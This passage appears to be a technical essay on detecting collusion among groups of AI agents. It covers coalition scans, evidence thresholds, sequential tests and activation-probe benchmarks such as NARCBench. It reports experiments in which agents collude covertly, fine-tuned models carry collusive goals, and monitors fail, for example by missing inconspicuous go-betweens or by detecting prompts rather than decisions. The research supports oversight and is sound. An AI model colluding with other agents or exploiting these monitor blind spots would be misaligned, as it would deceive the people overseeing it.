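The right-hand side takes about n multiplications and a similar number of additions. For four agents with ratios of 6, 5, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 7 × 6 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 75.6. Subtracting 1 and the sum of the ratios, 11.7, leaves 62.9. Four agents can form 11 coalitions, so the average ratio is about 5.7, which means the data are about 5.7 times as probable if a coalition chosen at random colludes as if nobody does. The coalition of the first two agents has a ratio of 30, but the average also includes coalitions that fit the data badly, such as the last two agents, whose ratio is 0.1.

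The same algebra can help an operator decide which agents to stop. If some coalition is colluding and all 11 were equally likely beforehand, the probability that an agent belongs to it is the share of the 62.9 that comes from coalitions including that agent. For agent i, that contribution is L_i times one less than the product of the other agents' brackets. For the first agent, this is 6 × (6 × 1.5 × 1.2 − 1) = 58.8, or 93% of the total. For the other three, the probabilities are 92%, 39% and 20%.

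Each of the four agents belongs to seven of the 11 coalitions, so each had a 64% probability of being involved before the monitor saw any scores. This is why the probability is still 39% for an agent whose own score is twice as probable if it is honest. Weighting all coalitions equally is a strong assumption, because it implies that about half of all agents in a large population are involved.

An analyst who expects small coalitions can weight each size differently and still avoid listing the groups. Putting a marker x next to each ratio gives

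(1 + 6x)(1 + 5x)(1 + 0.5x)(1 + 0.2x) = 1 + 11.7x + 37.8x² + 22.1x³ + 3x⁴,

where the number in front of x² is the sum over pairs, the number in front of x³ the sum over triples, and so on. A program can multiply in one bracket at a time, which takes about n²/2 multiplications, or some 720,000 for 1,200 agents.

Taking the maximum and taking the average can lead to different decisions on the same data. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best for every kind of coalition, and they doubt that one exists, because the best choice probably depends on how many groups are likely to collude and how clearly collusion shows in the scores. Computing time is not a reason to prefer the maximum or the average.

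### When the shortcut fails

Rose and colleagues assume for simplicity that agents' scores are independent, but they expect this assumption to fail in general. Agents in the same discussion read the same messages, and copies of one model may react to them similarly. If two agents have ratios of 6 and 5 only because both read the same alarming document, multiplying them to get 30 counts one piece of evidence twice. When scores are dependent, a coalition's ratio is no longer the product of its members' ratios, so the product formula for the average also fails.

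Rose and colleagues note that dependent scores need to be re-weighted using the estimated covariances, which measure how strongly each pair of scores varies together. If every pair of agents is equally correlated, the correction depends only on the size of the group, so sorting agents by score still finds the best group of each size. But if some pairs are more closely correlated than others, as when agents work in separate teams, an agent's contribution depends on who else is in the group, so sorting may miss the best coalition.

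The same difficulty arises even with perfect data when suspicion depends on the relations between agents. Suppose A writes half of a harmful program and B the other half, and neither half looks unusual. A adds a lot to the score of a group that contains B and nothing to any other, so A has no fixed place in a ranking. Neill gives a small numerical example that uses a different formula for combining actual and expected counts. Of the subsets of locations 1 and 2, the best is location 2 alone, so location 2 must rank above location 1. Once location 3 is available, the best subset is 1 and 3, so location 1 must rank above location 2, and no ranking can satisfy both requirements.

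The scans also don't check whether the agents they flag had any contact. Neill found the same problem on maps, where the highest-scoring set may combine zip codes from opposite corners of a county. One remedy is to run the ranked search separately within each location's neighbourhood, which keeps it fast. Requiring the members to form a connected group is harder. In another of Neill's examples, two locations with high counts are connected only through a third that has no cases. The best connected group needs all three, but the middle one ranks last. Among agents, the equivalent would be a go-between that doesn't look suspicious when scored alone.

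An exact search also cannot correct bad scores. If the scores measure something other than collusion, the scan will find the group with the most of that. In the experiments of Mohsin and Rahman, for instance, the scan's success in naming coalitions mostly reflected which agents had been told to collude.

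## How much evidence a large number of candidates requires

A scan always reports a most suspicious coalition, even when every agent is honest. Suppose 1,200 honest agents have independent scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scan for the group with the largest contrast S, which compares a group's scores with everyone else's, will pick out roughly the top half of the agents. Their scores average about 0.8, against −0.8 for the rest, which gives an S of 27.6 and a log likelihood ratio, S²/2, of about 382. The scores therefore appear to favour collusion by a factor of 10^166, even though the scan has only grouped together honest agents whose scores happened to be high.

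### The price is a logarithm

When the monitor names a single coalition in advance, that coalition's likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 over the data that honest agents produce. This is because multiplying each outcome's ratio by its probability under honesty gives its probability under collusion, and those probabilities add up to 1. Since the ratio is never negative, it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time, or those cases alone would push the average above 1. In general, the chance that honest agents produce a ratio of c or more is at most 1/c, a result known as Markov's inequality.

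Now suppose there are N candidate coalitions. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which statisticians call the union bound. The chance that any honest coalition reaches c is therefore at most N/c. To keep this below a chosen false-alarm rate α, the monitor needs c = N/α, or

ln c = ln N + ln(1/α).

The second term is the evidence needed for a single coalition, which is 4.6 for a 1% false-alarm rate. The first term, ln N, is the extra evidence needed because there are N candidates. For 1,200 agents, it is about 13.5 if the candidates are all pairs, 55.8 if they are all groups of ten, and 832 if they are all coalitions.

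Considering all coalitions instead of only pairs multiplies the number of candidates by more than 10^355, but it multiplies the evidence required by only about 62. Each new agent roughly doubles the number of coalitions and adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to the evidence required, so that evidence grows only in proportion to the population.

The union bound holds no matter how much the candidates overlap, but heavy overlap makes it pessimistic. The 1,200 honest agents above reached 382, less than half of 832, because groups with nearly the same members have nearly the same score, so each additional similar group adds little chance of a high score by luck. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, describe sharper bounds that count similar groups almost as one.

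### How visible the colluders must be

Whether 832 units of log evidence is a lot depends on how many agents supply them. Suppose collusion raises an agent's score by μ standard deviations on average. Each colluder then adds μ²/2 to the log likelihood ratio on average, and k colluders add kμ²/2. This matches the price of searching all C(n, k) groups of size k when

μ = √(2 ln C(n, k) / k).

The simplest alternative to a scan is to add up all the scores and ignore who they belong to. The total for 1,200 honest agents has a standard deviation of √1,200, or about 34.6. An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off at 104, and honest agents trigger it about once in 700 attempts. If 700 agents collude, they bring the total to 104 when each of their scores rises by 0.15. The table compares these two methods with a third, in which the monitor knows which group to check and sets a three-standard-deviation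 alarm on that group's total.

| Colluders among 1,200 agents | ln C(n, k) | Rise per colluder, scan | Rise per colluder, sum of all scores | Rise per colluder, group known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.5 | 3.7 | 52 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 0.95 |
| 35 | 155.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 341 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| 700 | 811 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Although there are about 10^24 possible groups of ten, a monitor that doesn't know which one is colluding needs a rise only about 3.5 times as large to detect it as a monitor that does. With 700 colluders, not knowing who they are barely increases the required rise, provided that the monitor uses the sum, where large coalitions are easiest to see. Small coalitions are easiest to see in the extreme values.

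These are break-even levels, at which a colluding group sets off the alarm only about half the time. The scan column also leaves out the allowance for the false-alarm rate. At 1%, that allowance raises the first two figures to 4.3 and 3.5. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, give a level that is certain to be enough. A scan's false-alarm rate and its rate of missed cases add up to at most δ if the rise is at least

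√(2 ln N / k) + 2√(2 ln(2/δ) / k).

For ten colluders and a δ of 10%, this is 4.9.

The table does not show that a small change in honest agents' scores can raise the sum about as much as a large coalition does. When 700 scores rise by 0.15, the average over all 1,200 agents rises by less than 0.09. A new kind of task that raised every honest agent's score by a tenth of a standard deviation would look the same. The sum is useful for detecting a very large coalition only if the operator knows its normal level very precisely and the scores are not strongly correlated, though scores from copies of one model may be.

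### The range between small and large

The scan and the sum need the same rise at about 35 colluders, which is close to the square root of 1,200. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove that the smallest rise detectable by any test changes form around the square root of n, the number of agents. Their result assumes independent normal scores and considers all groups of a known size k. When k is well below √n, the smallest detectable rise is of the order of √ln(n/k²). When k is well above √n, it is of the order of √n/k, which the plain sum achieves.

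The proof also limits every possible test. Guessing gives a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 100%. For k colluders among n agents, no test can get that total below 50% unless the rise exceeds √ln(1 + 0.69n/k²), which is 1.5 for ten colluders among 1,200 agents and 0.04 for 700. For ten colluders, some other test might do better than the scan when the rise is between 1.5 and the 3.3 that the scan needs.

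One simple method is to watch the highest score. In a population of 1,200 honest agents, the highest score exceeds 4.3 about 1% of the time. If ten agents collude and their scores each rise by 2.8, there is an even chance that at least one of them passes 4.3. At the same false-alarm rate, the scan needed a rise of 3.5, because its union bound accounts for every possible combination of ten agents.

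Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, worked out which tests are best for small fractions of raised scores. In their model, about n^(1−β) of n scores are raised, by √(2r ln n) each. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if

r > β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4, and r > (1 − √(1−β))² for β between 3/4 and 1,

and no test works below this boundary. The highest score reaches the boundary when β is at least 3/4, which means at most about n^(1/4) colluders. Between n^(1/4) and √n, other tests can detect collusion that the highest score misses. For 1,200 agents, this range runs from about 6 colluders to about 35.

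Donoho and Jin developed higher criticism for this range from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. The monitor picks a cut-off, counts the agents scoring above it, subtracts the number expected by chance, and divides by the standard deviation of the chance count. It repeats this for every cut-off and keeps the largest result. In one of their simulated cases, 1,000 of a million scores are raised by 2.04, which increases the sum of all the scores by only about two standard deviations. Chance alone would put about 20,700 scores above 2.04, and the raised scores add about 480, or 3.4 standard deviations. Above 4.08, chance would produce about 22 scores, and the raised ones add 21, or 4.4 standard deviations. The best cut-off is at twice the rise, because honest scores become rare faster than raised ones at higher cut-offs.

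Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary, even when the number of colluders and the size of the rise are unknown. But the guarantee is for very large n, and even ten billion scores may not be enough. If 100,000 of them are each raised by about 1.5, the case is above the boundary, but the expected result at the best cut-off is 2.29, below the maximum of about 2.50 that honest data alone typically produce. With 1,200 agents, the boundary can help in choosing which test to try, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will work.

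These results support Rose and colleagues' doubt that any one test is best for every coalition. A test that sums all the scores can barely detect a colluding pair, and one that uses only the highest score discards most of the evidence against 700 colluders. An operator can instead run the sum, the highest score and higher criticism side by side, each at a third of the allowed false-alarm rate. This adds only ln 3, or 1.1 units, to the evidence that each test needs.

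Having more candidates does not always make detection harder. Addario-Berry and colleagues construct a list of candidate groups on which every test is close to guessing, and a longer list, containing the first, on which a test is almost always right. This happens because they average the miss rate over all candidates, so adding groups that are easy to detect improves the average. But if the longer list contains every group of a given size, shortening it never makes detection harder.

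For groups of one size with no required structure, Choi and colleagues find that fast algorithms can detect essentially everything that any test can, so computing time does not limit detection in this case either.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A monitor can observe agents many times if they work together for hours. If an agent's scores in T rounds are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√T, so the rise needed in each round falls by a factor of √T. For ten colluders among 1,200, the monitor needs a rise of about 3.3 in a single round, but only 0.33 per round over 100 rounds.

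Having N candidates adds ln N to the evidence the monitor needs, and adds it only once over all rounds if the coalition keeps the same members. If a different group could collude each round, there would be N^T possible histories over T rounds. The added evidence would then be T ln N, and watching more rounds would not reduce the rise needed for detection. Agents are also harder to detect if they collude rarely. If a coalition colludes in only one round out of ten, its average rise is a tenth as large, so a monitor that averages over rounds needs 100 times as many rounds.

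Operators want to stop a run as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but checking repeatedly creates another set of candidates. A monitor that runs a fresh test every day with a 1% false-alarm rate has a 97% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. An inequality published by the mathematician Jean Ville in 1939 solves this problem. The monitor keeps a running product that starts at 1 and is multiplied by each round's likelihood ratio. If the agents are honest, the product's expected value after the next round always equals its current value, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once.

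The monitor is like a gambler who bets against the agents' honesty at fair odds. If the agents are honest, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. The operator can therefore stop the run once the gambler holds $100, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, without deciding beforehand how many rounds to watch. If the likelihood ratios in five rounds are 3, 0.5, 4, 6 and 5, the gambler's money goes from $1 to $3, $1.50, $6, $36 and $180, so the operator can stop the run after the fifth round.

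*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls the inequality "quite tight" in practice. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that if the operator knows when the run will end, a monitor can use a threshold below 1/α and still stop early, but may lose the guarantee if it continues past the planned end.

A monitor without a likelihood ratio can use a p-value, the probability that honest agents would look at least as suspicious as these do. Rose and colleagues recommend converting a p-value p into the factor (1 − p + p ln p) / (p (ln p)²). A round with a p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the evidence by about 4.5, much less than 1/p, which is 100. An unremarkable round with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.64. Four rounds at 0.01 would be enough to multiply the evidence by more than 100. Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests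 to future work.

Agents may also behave honestly at first and begin to collude later, after the honest rounds have lowered the product. Statisticians study this problem in large collections of data streams, such as sensors or hospital records, where a few unknown streams change. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) finds that, when the fraction of streams that change is small and within a certain range, the shortest achievable delay before detection grows with the logarithm of the number of streams, so having more candidates means a longer wait. The rules in *Asymptotically Optimal Quickest Change Detection In Multistream Data* (2018) average over the possible subsets of affected streams, much as a collusion monitor can average over coalitions.

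### Weights decide who pays

Ville's inequality also applies to a weighted average of many coalitions' accumulated likelihood ratios, because an average of fair bets is a fair bet. The weights must add up to 1, and the operator must fix them before seeing the data. The inequality doesn't apply to the largest ratio, because nobody could have known beforehand which coalition to bet on. A coalition with weight w sets off the alarm by itself once its own ratio reaches 1/(αw), rather than the 1/α it would need if it were the only candidate. This raises the log likelihood ratio it needs by ln(1/w).

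Among 1,200 agents, giving every coalition equal weight can raise the evidence needed against a pair by up to 832 units. The increase is largest when the scores strongly indicate that everyone else is honest. In the product formula for the average, each agent contributes a factor of (1 + L)/2, where L is the agent's likelihood ratio. An agent whose score strongly indicates honesty has an L near 0 and roughly halves the average, so the monitor needs more evidence against the pair as the evidence that the other 1,198 agents are honest gets stronger.

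A better choice is to give each size the same total weight and then divide it equally among the groups of that size. There are 1,199 possible sizes, from 2 to 1,200, so specifying the size takes ln 1,199, or 7.1, units of evidence. Picking out one pair from all the possible pairs takes another 13.5, so a pair requires 20.6 units in total. A group of ten requires 62.8, and a group of 600 requires about 835, only 3 more than before.

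An operator who thinks small coalitions are more likely can go further and give size k a total weight of 1/(k(k − 1)). These weights add up to just under 1. A pair now requires 14.2 units of evidence, close to the 13.5 it would require if the operator knew that exactly two agents were colluding. Even for a group of 600, the requirement rises only to about 841.

### The load of false alarms

In practice, a monitor can set its threshold without calculating ln N. Mohsin and Rahman run the complete scan on honest episodes and choose a threshold that only the desired share of those episodes would exceed. With 999 honest episodes and a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold would be the tenth-highest result. This method already accounts for the number of candidates, because some coalitions look suspicious by chance in honest episodes too. It also avoids relying on a formula for events too rare to observe.

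The method assumes that future honest groups resemble the ones used to set the threshold. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a monitor with a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate between two tasks, the actual rate was 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 honest groups of agents a day and one group that colludes. The honest groups produce 100 false alarms. On their harder set of unfamiliar tasks, Rose and colleagues' best method achieved a recall of 38% at this false-alarm rate. If the operator's monitor has the same recall, only about one alarm in 260 is real.

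To get only one false alarm a day from 10,000 groups, the operator needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which by the same logarithm takes only 4.6 more units of evidence. Confirming that the monitor achieves that rate is harder. Mohsin and Rahman's largest set has 3,894 honest episodes, on which a monitor would raise about four false alarms on average at a rate of 0.1%, but fewer than one at 0.01%. The operator could collect enough episodes within a week or two, if it could be sure that they were honest.

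## How well monitors that read model activations find colluding groups

The calculations so far assume that colluding agents tend to get higher suspicion scores than honest ones. Two experiments from 2026 test this for groups of agents, using scores from activation probes. Rose and colleagues built the NARCBench benchmark, on which the best probe methods detect some kinds of collusion almost perfectly. In November, Mohsin and Rahman argued that such probes mostly detect that an agent was told to collude, rather than that it decided to.

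### How a probe scores an agent

While a language model writes, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. In the Chinese model Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, each list contains 5,120 numbers. Rose and colleagues record the activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) of an agent's public message, in five layers near the middle of the model. They rescale each number and fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that finds the weighted sum that best separates colluders from honest agents. If z is the rescaled list for one layer and d is the list of weights, the agent's score is

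s = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₅₁₂₀d₅₁₂₀.

The model already computes its activations to write the message, so calculating the score adds only a few thousand multiplications per layer. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026) describes the probes as relatively cheap and simple to run. The probes need access to the activations, which developers have for their own models and anyone can get by running an open-weight model, but customers who use a closed model over the internet don't have.

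### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on simulated committee meetings. They wrote 50 scenarios in 17 domains, including medicine, insurance and sport, in which four agents discuss two options for three rounds and then vote. In the collusion version, two of the agents first use a private channel to plan how to steer the others towards the worse option. In one scenario, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients should receive a liver. The colluders are told in their prompts that the hospital's largest donor favours the less suitable patient, and are instructed to present this choice as a medical judgement. In the control version, all four agents are honest. Some honest agents were instructed to argue aggressively, so that the probes would not learn to treat forceful language as collusion. Of the 50 collusion runs, the training data included only the 36 that passed a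 check that both colluders had coordinated and voted as planned.

Rose and colleagues then applied the probes, without retraining, to six other types of task: reviewing code, recommending stocks, releasing software, editing a knowledge base, reviewing research and writing a news story. There were 72 of these runs, and half were controls. In another 40 runs, the agents played blackjack. In half of those, one agent counted cards and used ordinary table talk to tell a partner when the remaining deck favoured the players. Each pair invented its own code, so a monitor could not learn a fixed list of signals. In one game, complaining about the weather meant the partner should sit out the next hand.

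Five methods turn the four agents' data into one number for the group. As before, Peak Suspicion uses the highest score, and Deception Split uses the gap between the top two and bottom two. The Asymmetry Probe gives a classifier that gap along with the scores' average, variance and range. Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score and gives a classifier their activations in that order. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. The table gives each method's average AUROC on the six other task types, followed by its AUROC on blackjack.

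| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1 32B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.74 |
| Deception Split | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.88 / 0.99 | 0.69 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.40 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.77 |
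| Activation Alignment | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.58 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.99 |

For each model, at least one method scores 0.99 or 1.00 on blackjack. But no method is best throughout, and an operator would have to choose one before knowing the results. Deception Split has the highest average for Qwen on the six other tasks, but it does worse than guessing for GPT-OSS on blackjack. Results also vary widely between tasks. With Qwen, Peak Suspicion scores 1.00 on code review and 0.32 on software releases. The GPT-OSS average covers only three of the six task types, because in the other three every collusion attempt ended in a refusal or failed an audit.

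The test sets are too small to measure performance at a low false-alarm rate. The 38% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier comes from Llama on the six other tasks. Mohsin and Rahman point out that with at most 36 control runs, a 1% rate can only mean no false alarms. So 38% of the collusion runs scored higher than every control run, and a single unusual control run could have changed that figure considerably.

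Rose and colleagues also compared the probes with language models that read the table talk. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 colluding blackjack pairs. Anthropic's stronger Claude Sonnet 5, asked only to look for anything suspicious, flagged all 40 games, so it did not separate colluding pairs from honest ones. Given a description of the card-counting scheme and some examples, it made no mistakes. When its examples came from the committee task, which is closer to what the probes had learned from, it caught 11 of the 20 pairs with no false alarms. The probes' advantage over a strong text monitor was therefore largest when nobody knew what form the collusion would take.

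### Collusion without an instruction

The colluders in NARCBench are prompted to collude. To see whether the probes also work on collusion that arises without prompting, Rose and colleagues used a set-up that Shi, Zhang and Yang published in 2026. Two agents check each other's work, but a software bug stops them from sending enough of it for a proper check, and some agents approve it anyway. At least one agent did so in 229 of 480 rounds. The agents mentioned the coordination in only two of those rounds when explaining their verdicts or reflecting on them. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the three methods that use only the agents' scores were at chance.

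Some of these cases may not be collusion. Rose and colleagues say that telling deliberate collusion from poor judgement would take further analysis, and an agent that approved work it could not check may have had no plan to put into words. Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it also performed at chance (AUROC 0.50). A simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89 because the agents in those episodes discussed the collusion openly. The text was much more informative in these episodes than in the other set, but scores learned from instructed collusion were of little use in both.

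Rose and colleagues also tried to recreate the behaviour behind the July 2026 incident by giving agents a message board where someone had asked for help with a task. In 1,152 runs with four agents each, only four agents posted a solution. The best method reached an AUROC of 0.74, but four cases are too few to make that figure reliable.

### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse

Unlike an honest agent, an agent in a colluding pair has a prompt that tells it to collude, and it does so. A probe trained only on these two groups could learn to detect either the instruction or the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman therefore added a group of agents that receive the same secret instruction but refuse. Their prompts contain the colluders' briefing and invitation, followed by a note that the agent has thought about it and decided not to take part. A probe that detects collusion should give these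 agents low scores.

The benchmark has 2,500 episodes in which committees of three to eight agents take a vote, and 1,476 in which a board reviews a code change. Copies of Qwen3-14B play the agents in the main experiments. Some episodes contain honest behaviour that looks like collusion, such as agents using a private channel to make sure the committee examines the evidence properly. Every instruction comes in five wordings, and Mohsin and Rahman always tested a probe on wordings and scenarios not in its training data. They added these controls after an early version of the benchmark proved too easy. A probe had reached an AUROC of 1.00 on it, but it also flagged every "colluder" who had no partners.

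Mohsin and Rahman identify a problem with scoring a group after it has voted. A collusion attempt counts as successful only if every colluder votes for the target option, so a monitor can find successful attempts by looking at the votes. The rule "flag the committee if anyone voted for the target" has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote and catches nothing before it. For language models reading the discussion, the AUROC is 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman write that the NARCBench committee runs have the same flaw. One appendix of the NARCBench paper describes taking activations from the three rounds of discussion, but another describes taking them from the final vote. In either case, Rose and colleagues kept only collusion runs in which both colluders voted for the target.

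Mohsin and Rahman instead score each committee before the vote and include all 1,000 collusion attempts, of which 412 succeeded. Under these conditions, most monitors miss most of the collusion:

| Monitor | Recall at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probe | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| NARCBench method, retrained on the new committees | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| Word-based classifier | 0.20 | 0.68 |
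| Best language model reading the discussion | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Probe trained with refusers and other honest look-alikes | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 0.45 | 0.91 |

### The instruction or the decision

The retrained NARCBench method distinguishes colluders from agents that refused to collude at about chance level (AUROC 0.46). In the committees it was trained on, every colluder had a secret briefing and no honest agent did, so it apparently learned to recognise the briefing.

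Adding refusers to the training data produces a probe that catches 86% of collusion attempts and separates colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. But only the refusers' prompts contain a note about declining, so the probe can separate the two groups by detecting whether the note is there. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the briefing and the private messages from each agent's context and ran the same public messages through the model again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In similar tests on code review and with two other models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instruction seems to account for much of the signal but not all of it.

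Removing the briefing also gives the probe inputs unlike any in its training data, which could by itself reduce its accuracy. Another test avoids this problem by using episodes in which the agents received the briefing but ignored it, neither agreeing to anything in private nor backing the target in the vote. The probe still flagged 59% of these episodes, compared with 90% of those in which the colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. When the monitor ran during the discussion, it usually raised the alarm in the round when the briefing arrived.

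Even a monitor with no access to the model can be good at separating colluders from agents with no special instruction. A classifier that used message length, speaking order, number of messages and committee size did this with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC fell to 0.54 when it had to separate colluders from refusers. High scores on benchmarks without refusers are therefore weak evidence that a monitor detects collusion.

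The NARCBench paper does not cite or reply to this critique, but Rose and colleagues had already listed the influence of prompts as a limitation. They note that the final prompt in the committee task is identical for all four agents and that the collusion instruction appears only in the earlier system prompt. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should if nothing in the data distinguishes them. Neither point resolves the objection, because a model's activations depend on its whole context, including the system prompt, and no honest agent in either half had a secret instruction for the probe to find. The near-perfect blackjack results are open to the same doubt, because the card counters were told in their system prompts that they were secretly working as a team.

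Mohsin and Rahman also question the comparison with text monitors. In 57% of committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman used a language model to label which option each message supported, then trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier caught only 5% of all attempts, and none of the 57%. They treat this as a limit on what can be detected from the public discussion, and conclude that the probe's large lead comes mainly from its access to the briefing. But the monitors that read the full text caught 10% to 25% of attempts, so the wording contains evidence that is not in the labels. The limit applies to monitors that track agents' positions, and a stronger language model might detect more attempts from the same text.

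### Probes trained on free choices

A probe can't identify colluders by detecting the instruction to collude if every agent receives it. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the collusion briefing and told them they could choose whether to take part. By a broad definition, 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused. A probe trained on the clearest cases separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. It also separated the instructed colluders from refusers in the main benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.93, or 0.73 without the briefing. The activations therefore contain some information about the decision to collude.

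This did not make the probe a good alarm, since it caught only 19% of committee attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Adding honest agents who had not been briefed on collusion to the training data raised this to 30%, and adding agents who could choose whether to coordinate honestly raised it to 45%. Training on more joiners did not help. The worst false alarms came from honest agents who had coordinated in private, which suggests that the probe partly detects agreement with a partner.

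### Goals trained into the weights

An agent might also acquire a harmful goal during training, and then no prompt would contain it. Mohsin and Rahman simulated this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on replies from agents that had colluded, after deleting the briefing. They fine-tuned another copy on replies from honest coordinators. They then placed these copies, or the original model, in ten new scenarios where every agent received the same honest prompt. In a pilot, copies trained on colluders' replies voted for the target 96% of the time, and the others never did.

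Both probes could distinguish these copies from the copies trained on honest replies, with an AUROC of 0.995 for the probe trained with refusers and 0.93 for the probe trained on free choices. A word-based classifier reached 0.81, even though it had the advantage of training on these same episodes. The probes still reached 0.99 and 0.89 on messages written before any colluder had argued for the target in public.

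Neither probe worked well at the threshold set on the main benchmark. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group that contained the altered copies, but also 21% of groups with the honestly trained copies and 28% of groups with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The probes may also have detected a writing style rather than a goal, because they learned from the messages of instructed colluders and the altered copies learned to write such messages.

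Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probes respond to a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, whatever its source. When they erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. Adding the direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. If this interpretation is right, a probe is most useful when the operator can't find the instruction by reading the prompts, for example because an attacker slipped it into a document that the agent read.

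### Why these experiments do not test the subset count

Scanning every possible coalition did not improve detection. Mohsin and Rahman compared three ways of using the scores from the probe trained with refusers. The highest single score caught 86% of attempts, the scan that adds up log likelihood ratios caught 85%, and the scan that contrasts a group with everyone else caught 76%. The first two are practically the same. The contrast scan may be somewhat worse, although its margin of error overlaps with the others. It did worst on coalitions of seven, which leave at most one outsider for comparison.

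The highest score probably worked so well because the instruction was visible in each colluder's activations, so one member was enough to reveal the group. Scans are more useful when the evidence on each agent is weak. They can also identify the whole coalition, as the contrast scan did here without knowing its size, although the visible instruction made this easier.

The largest group in either experiment had eight agents, which can form only 247 coalitions. Allowing for that many candidates adds at most ln 247, or 5.5, to the log evidence a monitor needs, compared with 832 for 1,200 agents. The experiments therefore show how good the scores are, but not how a monitor performs when the number of coalitions is enormous.

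Detection got much worse on most task types when Rose and colleagues enlarged their groups from four agents to eight, using Qwen3-32B, but having more honest agents, and so more possible coalitions, explains only a small part of the drop. With two colluders, Peak Suspicion's average AUROC on the six task types other than blackjack fell from 0.84 to 0.51, and the best method reached only 0.64. Blackjack detection stayed nearly perfect. If scores are independent and follow a bell curve, an AUROC of 0.84 in a group of four means that collusion raises each colluder's score by about 1.4 standard deviations. The same rise in a group of eight would give an AUROC of about 0.78. The rest of the decline must have another cause, perhaps that discussions among eight agents differ too much from those in the training data.

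A similar calculation suggests that, to keep false alarms at 1%, a monitor that uses the highest score needs a threshold of about 3.0 standard deviations for eight honest agents and 4.3 for 1,200. When agents could choose whether to collude, the probe trained with refusers gave joiners an average score of 4.9, which is above the threshold for 1,200 agents who had never seen the instruction. But it gave refusers an average of 2.2. If 1,200 agents read the same instruction and all refused, and their scores varied as much as those of normal messages, the highest would typically be about 5.5. If an invitation to collude spread widely, the highest-scoring honest agent could therefore score above a typical colluder.

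## Following communication links and shared channels

The probes in these experiments score agents one at a time, without using records of who wrote to whom. Rose and colleagues' definition of collusion requires the colluders to have exchanged information, so these records can rule out many coalitions before a monitor scores anyone. The records form a communication graph, in which agents are points and a link joins any two that exchanged information. A coalition is connected if information can get between any two members through members alone.

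### Counting connected coalitions

Suppose 20 agents form a chain in which each can write only to its neighbours. A connected coalition is then an unbroken stretch of the chain, determined by its two ends, so there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 such coalitions. If 19 agents can instead write only to one central agent, every connected coalition consists of the central agent and at least one of the others, which gives 2^19 − 1 = 524,287 coalitions.

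| Pattern | Links | Connected coalitions | Agents to watch to see every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents in a chain | 19 | 190 | 10 |
| 20 agents in a ring | 20 | 361 | 10 |
| 20 agents, one of them central | 19 | 524,287 | 1 |
| 20 agents, all linked to each other | 190 | 1,048,555 | 19 |
| 1,200 agents in sealed teams of four | 1,800 | 3,300 | 900 |

The chain and the central pattern have the same number of links, but the central pattern allows about 2,800 times as many coalitions. It is still much easier to monitor, because every message goes to or from the central agent. In the chain, a monitor has to watch every second agent. The number of coalitions is therefore a poor measure of how hard a population is to monitor, even after excluding those that the links make impossible.

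Sealed teams shorten the list of possible coalitions most. Each team of four has 11 possible coalitions, so 300 teams have 3,300. The extra log evidence a monitor needs to account for the number of candidates falls from 832 to 8.1.

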